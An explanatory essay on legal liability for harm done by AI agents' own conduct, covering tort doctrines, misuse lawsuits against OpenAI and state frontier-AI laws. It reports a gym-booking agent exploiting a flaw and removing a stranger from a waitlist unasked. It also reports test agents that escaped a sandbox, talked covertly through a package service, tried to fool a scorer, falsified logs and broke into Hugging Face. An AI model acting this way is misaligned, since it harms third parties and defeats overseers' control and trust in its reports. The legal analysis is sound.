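# Legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system's own conduct

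## What does it mean for a harm to come from the system's own conduct?

Legal responsibility for AI agents concerns who must compensate an injured person, and who may be fined or prosecuted, when an AI agent does damage. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. Courts and prosecutors dealing with a dangerous technology usually start by looking for a person who meant the harm or carelessly caused it. With an AI agent they may find no such person, because the system may take a damaging step that its user never asked for and its maker never wanted. Few US statutes or court decisions mention AI agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Lawyers therefore rely on older rules that judges and legislatures made for careless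 people, faulty goods, dangerous animals and employees.

### The fitness-class case

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported what may be Australia's first known hack by an AI agent that had not been told to hack. A technology professional, called Andrew in press reports, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to get him a place in a popular morning gym class. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source program, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer and takes actions on its own initiative. The agent used Anthropic's language model Claude. It found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes weeks beyond the normal limit according to some reports, and months beyond it according to others.

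Andrew then asked the agent whether it could improve his position on a waiting list. According to AusCERT (2026), an Australian cyber-security response team, the agent removed another member in what it called a test of its capabilities. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes its message to Andrew: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The removal succeeded and moved Andrew from fourth place to third. The booking software did not adequately check that the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it. Andrew asked the agent to put the other member back, but it could not. Security Affairs' *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* recounts that he then had the agent draft an email warning the software's supplier about the flaw, and that he read the draft before telling the agent to send it.

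In some retellings, including Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the stranger lost a place in the class itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, gives a more careful account, describing a removal from the waiting list that the user did not explicitly approve and the agent could not reverse. ASD relied on the ABC report, so these details come from journalism, not a court's findings.

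A lost place in the queue for a gym class is a very small harm, but the pattern extends well beyond gyms. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes dozens of AI breaches that follow the same pattern, in which humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means.

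The roles in the gym case recur in nearly every dispute of this kind. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. Here, Anthropic developed the model and the OpenClaw project developed the software around it. The deployer is the person or company that puts the system to work, and the user is whoever gives it a task. Andrew was both deployer and user, but if the gym had offered its members a booking assistant, the gym would have been the deployer and Andrew only a user. The stranger on the waiting list is a third party, an injured person who has no contract with the developer or the user. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, groups model makers and builders of the surrounding software together as developers, because an injured outsider can seldom tell which of them had the relevant control.

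### What makes the conduct the system's own

"Conduct" here doesn't imply that the system has a mind. If a programmer writes a script that cancels the first name on a list, the computer merely carries out the programmer's plan. Nobody wrote that step into Andrew's agent. Interface points to three properties that produce this gap between the plan and the action: people give agents high-level goals without detailed instructions, agents can take many kinds of action in many settings, and they change their approach when circumstances change.

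English lawyers have tried to define the same idea. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led group that publishes non-binding statements on how existing law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it issued a statement on harms that nobody caused deliberately, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the drafters meant that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited ability to control the output.

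The useful question is whether any human intended the harmful action. A looser definition is common in the press. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the reporter Loreben Tuquero, for *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions. That definition is far too broad for a legal test, because people use agents so that they don't have to outline every action. Andrew, for example, did not outline which button the agent should click on the gym's website.

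### Four versions of the same harm

Keep the stranger's removal fixed and change only what the people around the agent wanted, knew and did.

- The user wanted the hack. Andrew tells the agent to move him up the list by cancelling other people's bookings.
- The user was careless. Andrew wants nobody removed. But he has already seen the agent get round the gym's booking limit, and he still lets it work on the waiting list without asking to approve its changes.
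- The developer was careless. Andrew gives a clear instruction and checks what he can see. The developer's own tests had shown the agent exploiting flaws in websites, and the company released it anyway with no safeguard against this.
- Everyone took reasonable care. The developer tested for this behaviour and added sensible safeguards. Andrew told the agent to follow the gym's rules and supervised it. The agent removes the stranger all the same, by a route that nobody expected.

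The stranger suffers the same loss in each case, but the category of harm depends on what people intended. If Andrew wants the hack, the result is misuse harm, meaning harm that a human user intended and used the system to bring about. If neither Andrew nor the developer wants it, the result is autonomous-conduct harm, meaning harm from an action the system took that neither its user nor its developer intended. Carelessness does not change the category, so autonomous-conduct harm can still be somebody's fault.

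To place the real case among these versions, we would need evidence about what Andrew knew when he asked about the waiting list, which permissions he had given the agent, and what the developers had seen in testing. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) notes that he never asked for anyone to be removed. That is enough to rule out misuse harm, but he may still have been careless.

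### Where the line blurs

The most obvious difficult cases involve vague instructions. A user who types "get me in, whatever it takes" has neither asked for a hack nor ruled one out. ASD says that ambiguous instructions make unsafe actions more likely, and warns of "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves the stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant. Interface asks whether the fault in such a case lies with the user, for not wording the request more carefully, or with the developer, for not building an agent that copes with ordinary ambiguity. People asking a human assistant for a favour leave a great deal unsaid, including things like "don't cancel a stranger's booking". Vague requests also create an evidence problem, because a user who does want a hack has good reason to make one.

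An outsider can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads during its work. The attacker intends the resulting harm but may be impossible to find. From the perspective of the user and the developer, who did not intend it, the harm is autonomous. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) discusses an agent that a fraudster deceives into authorising a payment. The payment may count as legally authorised even though the customer exercised no meaningful judgement when it was made. Concepts such as deception and reasonable care are hard to apply in this case because lawyers developed them around human behaviour.

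Developers can also steer an agent covertly. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent whose developer has used settings hidden from the user to make it favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. This is deliberate conduct by the developer, carried out through software, rather than misuse by the user or autonomous conduct by the agent.

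Some harms come from known tendencies that people ignore. Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage, in an interview for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). The owner did not intend what the tiger did but knew that it could happen. Nelson thought this a decent framework, though he was not sure that the comparison went quite that far. The framework applies to users as much as to developers. ASD now advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a human review and approve what they do. Someone who reads that advice and then lets an agent work unsupervised on other people's bookings overnight still does not intend harm, but cannot easily claim to have been unaware of the risk.

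Even a specialist monitor can blur the distinction between a system's own conduct and someone's misuse of it. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an incident entry with AI-generated text that does not represent the organisation's official view, describes the system as "used and misused". Used that loosely, "misused" covers any bad outcome and leaves open who misused the system.

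### Tort, crime and regulation

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Tort law matters most to third parties because it doesn't require a contract. The stranger on the waiting list could bring a claim despite never having agreed to anything with Andrew or Anthropic.

The state enforces criminal law by prosecuting and punishing offenders. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a mental state such as intent or recklessness. Australia's federal Criminal Code, for instance, makes it an offence to access or modify restricted data without authorisation. According to AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime*, the drafters made the computer offences technology-neutral and focused them on the intent and outcome of the conduct.

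Regulation sets duties in advance, and an agency can enforce them whether or not anyone has been harmed. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators can fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions. These fines go to public funds, whereas tort damages go to the person who was harmed.

### What an injured person must prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant, the person who sues, must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and caused damage as a result. The harm must also be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind, and the defendant's conduct must be its proximate cause, meaning that the two are closely enough connected. Interface gives the example of a customer who falls through a cellar hatch that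 a café owner left open while restocking. To decide what reasonable care required, courts look at industry standards, research and official guidance. A negligence claim against Andrew would therefore depend on how he instructed and supervised the agent, and one against the developer on how it tested the agent and what safeguards it put in place.

Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. The claimant focuses on whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the damage, rather than on how the manufacturer behaved. If a portable charger catches fire in normal use, the manufacturer pays unless it can prove that the charger was sound when it left the manufacturer's control. The stranger would have to point to a defect in the agent, perhaps a missing confirmation step.

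Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even if the defendant was careful. Courts and legislatures mostly limit it to particular things, such as certain animals, and to abnormally dangerous activities, which remain highly dangerous even when done carefully. The claimant must prove that the animal or activity falls within the rule and that it caused the harm. Interface gives the examples of a dog that bites despite its owner's precautions and a chemical plant that poisons nearby villages despite meeting every safety standard.

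Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, such as that of employer and employee. If an electrician wires a house badly and it burns, the homeowners can claim against the company that employs the electrician. They must prove that the electrician committed a wrong, that the company employed the electrician, and that the wrong was connected to the job, but they don't have to prove that the company itself was careless.

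Each of these claims also needs a loss that the law will compensate, and the gym case is weak on this point. Interface notes that purely economic losses, such as earnings from a missed job opportunity, can be hard to bring within tort law. A lower place in the queue for an exercise class is an even smaller loss. If the list had been for surgery, the same code could have caused a physical injury.

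### Why nobody can sue the agent

The agent itself is not on this list of defendants. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that only legal persons can owe duties, be sued or pay damages, and that these are human beings, companies and other bodies the law recognises. An AI agent also owns no property, so even a successful claim against it would yield nothing. Software is not a legal person in Australia, and the UK taskforce started from the same premise for English law, as lawyers at Pinsent Masons pointed out when the draft appeared. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* considers it unlikely that US courts will treat agents as independent legal actors. Lawmakers could in principle make AI systems legal persons, as companies already are, but they have not done so in these countries.

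Responsibility has to fall on a person or company instead. The technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News that in the gym case it could be the user who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, or the operator of the vulnerable booking system. A cloud provider could also be responsible if it hosts the model. *Agentic AI*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Mallesons, predicts that organisations will in many cases be liable for what their agents do, under consumer, contract and privacy law as well as negligence. That prediction is about organisations, but Andrew was a private individual.

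Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. Many scholars think that opaque and unpredictable systems upset ordinary ideas of causation and leave existing liability rules inadequate, a view that Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) labels "technological exceptionalism". Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the UK taskforce's question as whether, and when, people who did not intend to cause harm may be liable for harm from the use of AI. By contrast with those scholars, the taskforce concluded that contract, negligence, product liability and other established doctrines can largely cope without a special regime, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. The taskforce's statement is not law, but it is likely to carry weight. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that English judges have adopted its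 earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

### Two purposes of liability

Each of these bodies of law should be judged by how well it compensates injured people and prevents further harm. An injured person should be able to recover the loss from someone who can pay, without having to prove facts that only the developer could know. The cost should fall on whoever could have stopped the harm, so that they have a reason to stop the next one. If the threat of liability works, it works before anyone is hurt, by giving companies a financial reason to look for dangerous behaviour before release.

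More than one party may need a reason to take care. Interface warns that if users escape liability whenever an agent is highly autonomous, they may deploy such agents carelessly. Its preferred arrangement leaves both users and developers with some liability.

A measure that serves one of these purposes can also fail to serve another. A public fund could pay every victim promptly but give developers no reason to test anything, while a large fine might change a developer's habits but leave the victim with nothing. The choice between strict liability and reasonable care, which Axios calls a core dispute, matters most in the version of the gym case where everyone was careful. Somebody would still owe the stranger for any loss that the law recognises under strict liability, but the stranger would bear the loss alone under a rule of reasonable care.

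## How do laws built around misuse assign blame?

Suppose that Andrew had asked for the stranger's removal. The stranger's lawyer would know straight away whom to sue, because the case follows a pattern much older than AI:

1. A human forms a harmful purpose. Andrew decides to take other people's places.
2. A tool serves that purpose. The agent finds the flaw in the booking system and uses it as he asked.
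3. The human bears the main liability, since the harm is his own plan carried out.
4. The supplier of the tool answers only for making the wrong easier, and usually only if it had reason to expect the wrong.

This is the misuse model. The supplier comes last, and most questions about the supplier concern the wrongdoer: what the company knew about him and whether it could have kept him from getting the tool. In 2026 the model shaped lawsuits against AI companies and the controls those companies place on their users. It explains only part of the new state laws on advanced AI.

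### What a supplier owes to a stranger

A shop that sells a hammer is not liable when the buyer hits somebody with it. In US tort law, a crime that another person freely chooses to commit often breaks the chain of proximate cause between an earlier careless act and the harm. A large exception applies when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the street door broken after a series of burglaries cannot escape liability by blaming the next burglar.

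Negligent entrustment applies similar reasoning to people who hand over dangerous things. The usual example is a car owner who lends the car to a visibly drunk friend. The claimant must show that the owner controlled the car and knew or should have known that this friend was likely to drive dangerously, and that the friend's driving caused the injury. The owner can be liable even if the car has no defects, because the carelessness lies in the choice of driver.

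In April 2026 a San Francisco woman, suing as Jane Doe, asked a California court to treat a chatbot account much like those car keys. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint from her lawyers at Edelson PC, concerns her former boyfriend, who used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to produce dozens of clinical-looking psychological reports about her. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts, and later threatened her. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

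In the entrustment claim, Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI controlled the man's access, knew from its own flag and then from her letter that this particular user was dangerous, and left him with the tool anyway. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal the same day, but on 29 August it restored his access and apologised. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she alleges that she heard nothing more.

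If the emails are as Doe quotes them, her evidence of what OpenAI knew is fairly strong, but one piece of it is weaker than it looks. Her complaint says a human reviewer restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) repeats this. Doe knows the title only from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after the reviewer's decision. She has no direct access to his chat logs, so she cannot yet show that the conversation existed when the reviewer looked.

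Doe makes five other claims: ordinary negligence, negligent failure to warn, strict product liability for a defective design, strict product liability for failure to warn, and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. The design claim doesn't fit the misuse model well. Entrustment assumes a sound tool in the hands of a dangerous person, but Doe alleges that the tool helped make the user dangerous by shaping his harmful purpose, as well as making the wrong easier to carry out. She says OpenAI's GPT-4o rated him a "level 10 in sanity", treated helicopters near his home as surveillance and described her concern for him as abuse.

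An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". The spokesperson added that OpenAI was still improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support.

On 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General filed a broader case, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a long list of harms. One is a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which a student killed two people and injured six. The state alleges that he asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring national attention and when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun minutes before he opened fire.

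Florida's lawyers write that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters. That phrase describes an accomplice, so it leaves the gunman as the main wrongdoer. To show what OpenAI knew, Doe relies on warnings about one man, whereas Florida relies heavily on what the company knew about its product in general. The state quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". Such general knowledge would matter just as much if no user had meant any harm.

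Florida brings four claims under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and for collecting young children's data. It also sues for negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, and fraudulent misrepresentation, and asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the trade practices act, but that money would go to the state. The widow of one victim has filed her own lawsuit.

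Causation will be difficult to prove in all of these cases. Anyone on a campus can find out when the student union is busy, and OpenAI can argue that the gunman would have gone ahead without ChatGPT. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims in similar suits, including one over a man who killed his mother and then himself, to depend on causation. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which is easier to prove than that it was the only cause.

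### Controls aimed at the user

If the danger comes from a person, the obvious precaution is to control that person. AI companies do this through terms of use, account bans, identity checks and refusals of dangerous requests.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", as well as profiling people by their behaviour or personal traits. These terms bind the user, and Doe is not a party to them, but they still help her indirectly. They gave OpenAI grounds to ban the man, and her lawyers cite them to show that the company had already identified this kind of conduct as harmful.

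A ban works only while the company keeps it in place, and in Doe's case OpenAI lifted it after a day. Bans also work badly if the company doesn't know who its users are, because a banned user can open another account. Florida's complaint about identity concerns children. The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it.

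Refusals apply to individual requests rather than to accounts. Doe's lawyers allege that OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines directed its models to refuse harassing and violent content and to reject false premises. They allege that by the time of GPT-4o, the company had replaced both rules with instructions to stay in the conversation. Doe wants the court to prohibit ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Such an order would have protected her even if OpenAI had never learned that her former boyfriend was a stalker.

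None of these controls would have done much to help the stranger at the gym. Andrew broke no obvious rule by asking for a place in a class, so no company would have had a reason to ban him beforehand. Checking his passport would not have changed what the agent did. The agent had no dangerous request to refuse, since people use such agents to book things. Banning Andrew afterwards would leave the same model available to everyone else.

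Refusal is the easiest of these controls to adapt. A developer could train an agent to check its own next step as well as the user's request, and to stop before it cancels someone else's booking. But this is a control on the system, so if it is missing, the developer should explain why, and the user's character is irrelevant.

### California's SB 53, clause by clause

Legislators have gone further than the courts in separating misuse from a system's own conduct. The leading example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

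In the act's opening findings, legislators express concern about catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses" and "malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. This distinction is close to the one between misuse harm and autonomous-conduct harm, although "malfunction" doesn't quite describe an agent that pursues its task too well.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing one of these things:

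- **Weapons assistance.** The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is the misuse model in its purest form, with a human who wants the weapon and a tool that helps.
- **Unsupervised conduct.** With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This clause reaches the system's own conduct.
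- **Evading control.** The model escapes the control of its developer or its user. This is the system's own conduct too, and the clause requires no human wrongdoer.

The clause on unsupervised conduct is broader than the label "autonomous" suggests, because it depends on supervision and does not require proof of intent. It could cover a user who orders an agent to attack a power company and then stops supervising it, as well as a user whose agent attacks the company unasked. Investigators can often establish from records whether anyone was supervising the agent.

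The comparison with a human offender lets an official classify what the model did without deciding that software can commit a crime. It is incomplete, however, because murder and theft depend on a state of mind, and the statute gives no guidance on which state of mind to imagine for the model. That question doesn't arise for cyberattacks, which fall outside the comparison, but the statute doesn't define "cyberattack".

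One exclusion again reflects a focus on misuse. A risk does not count if it comes from information in the model's output that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. That makes sense for a weapon recipe, but it has little bearing on an agent that takes actions. Another exclusion does matter for agents, which always combine a model with other software. It covers harm from such a combination only if the model did not materially contribute, so a developer cannot escape the definition merely because someone else's program, such as OpenClaw, connected its model to the outside world.

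### What SB 53 requires of developers

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

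Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
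- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the list's item on deception applies before anyone is harmed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The list also determines whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

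The penalties under SB 53 are modest for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation, so a company whose model kills 60 people owes no penalty under SB 53 if its documents and reports met the law's requirements and it had followed its framework.

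This was a deliberate drafting choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy, and the paper describes the act as a critical first step. This seems a reasonable way to learn about autonomous conduct before many people have suffered from it, but it does almost nothing to compensate those who are harmed.

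### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states have largely copied the Californian definition. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same clauses on weapons, unsupervised conduct and evading control, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Some summaries still give a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, which the amended text does not contain.

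Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The definition in *SB0315* (Illinois General Assembly) opens with the same wording and thresholds. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) sorts the dangers in this definition into weapons assistance, autonomous attacks and escape from the developer's control. The main addition is a yearly audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an independent auditor must check whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act and explain each deviation. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the audit.

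| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

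In December 2026, therefore, only the Californian law is in force. In practice it has effects beyond California, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

The European Union covers a similar list of dangers in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which applies to providers of the most advanced models, lists loss of control among the risks they must assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and attributes it partly to models whose behaviour departs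 from what humans intended. The definition does not require a malicious user. The code itself carries no fines and gives an injured person no claim for compensation, but the AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers that breach the underlying duties.

### What is left for the victim

The American statutes give injured people no more help. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can recover penalties. The New York act expressly creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue over a violation. In Illinois, the attorney general has exclusive authority to enforce the law, as Levi and colleagues note. California does let employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers sue and recover their legal fees, but it gives no equivalent right to the people those employees were trying to protect.

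California and New York both preserve remedies under other law, so a victim can still bring an ordinary tort claim. The statutes may also help with evidence, because a victim could cite a developer's failure to do what it promised in its published framework as a sign of carelessness. The incident reports would often be more useful, but both states exempt them from their public records laws. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, and in a misuse case the developer will naturally blame the user.

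### When nobody has the harmful purpose

In the real gym case, Andrew wanted only a class, so the misuse model fails at its first step. The step about the tool fails too, because although the agent served a human purpose, that purpose was harmless, and the harm came from the means the agent chose. Without a wrongdoer, nobody bears the main liability. The supplier isn't liable either, because the model treats a supplier's liability as a contribution to someone else's wrong. A court that insisted on taking the steps in order would therefore award the stranger nothing.

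Negligent entrustment concerns handing a dangerous thing to an unfit person. It fails here for the narrower reason that Andrew was not unfit, and nothing about him would have warned Anthropic or the OpenClaw project. The doctrine almost fits Andrew's own conduct, since he entrusted his task to an agent that he may already have seen getting round the gym's booking limit. But it requires an unfit person to receive the dangerous thing, and here the agent is the dangerous thing.

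The absence of a wrongdoer also helps the claimant in one respect, because the developer cannot argue that a stranger's crime broke the chain of causation. Doe's case against OpenAI rests mainly on knowledge and control, and neither requires a human wrongdoer. A developer may know from its own tests that an agent exploits flaws in websites, much as OpenAI allegedly knew that one of its users was dangerous, and it has far more control over the agent than over any customer. It remains uncertain how closely the developer's knowledge must match the harm. For example, a company may have seen its agent exploit booking systems in testing but never seen it remove a stranger from a list.

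## What does the attack on Hugging Face show about existing law?

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents left an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and given them their task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. Liability therefore doesn't have to be divided among separate parties, but it is still unclear whether any existing rule makes OpenAI liable.

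### What the agents did

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent tries to break into a piece of software with a known weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their skill accurately. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an environment whose only outside connection was through an internal service that fetched software packages.

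The most detailed outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. On 8 July OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had impossible tasks because the weakness in their target did not let anyone in, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents' activity in the package service and turned the service into a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

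Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the automated scorer to check their transcripts, the logs of each agent's reasoning and actions, and reject any flag obtained improperly. They therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. On 11 July about 700 of them were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face had both described the attack as a search for the test's answers.

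The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package service and moving through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They entered Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

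This is autonomous-conduct harm, but it differs from the gym case. Andrew wanted no hacking at all, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to hack and expected them to stay inside a contained environment. OpenAI's position is like that of a firing range owner when a bullet clears the back wall and hits a cow on the next farm. The owner did not mean to hit the cow, but he chose to have people shooting there and chose the height of the wall.

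METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. In a human hacker's trial, that recognition would be strong evidence of intent. It's unclear how a court could use it here, because the agent cannot be a defendant and no rule automatically treats an agent's reasoning as its developer's knowledge.

The logs may be unreliable evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the log so that it showed a different command from the one they had run, though METR saw this only on a small scale. METR also had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and it says those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the published report, but METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. A claimant's lawyers would want the original logs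 and an expert to check them.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

SB 53 covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but OpenAI had no duty to report this one, as KQED explained the week the company disclosed it. The reporting duty depends on an incident's consequences. Although the agents had escaped OpenAI's control, nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

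KQED gives the further reason that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is less certain. The exclusion belongs to the item on models that deceive their developer and covers tests designed to provoke such deception, whereas ExploitGym measures hacking. A regulator could cite METR's findings about falsified transcripts to argue that the item did apply. It would then have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI in order to defeat its controls or monitoring, when they seem mostly to have been trying to fool a scorer. It would also have to show that their conduct revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

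Any report under SB 53 would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to the public. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED found no comparable duty for a company whose models do the hacking. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong. The governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, and Wiener then worked with him on one he would sign.

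The consequences of this gap became clearer in the autumn. According to California's later complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The larger number emerged during an investigation in which the state had served a subpoena. Officials had a reason to ask because the victim of one incident had gone public.

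Officials in other states looked to laws that were not written for AI agents. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand information. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced in Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Pennsylvania's announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, and Alabama's says that OpenAI "unleashed" it. Neither word fits a model that escaped from an internal test. The distinction matters because consumer law mostly concerns what a company sells and what it tells its customers.

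### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may add once it identifies them. Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law.

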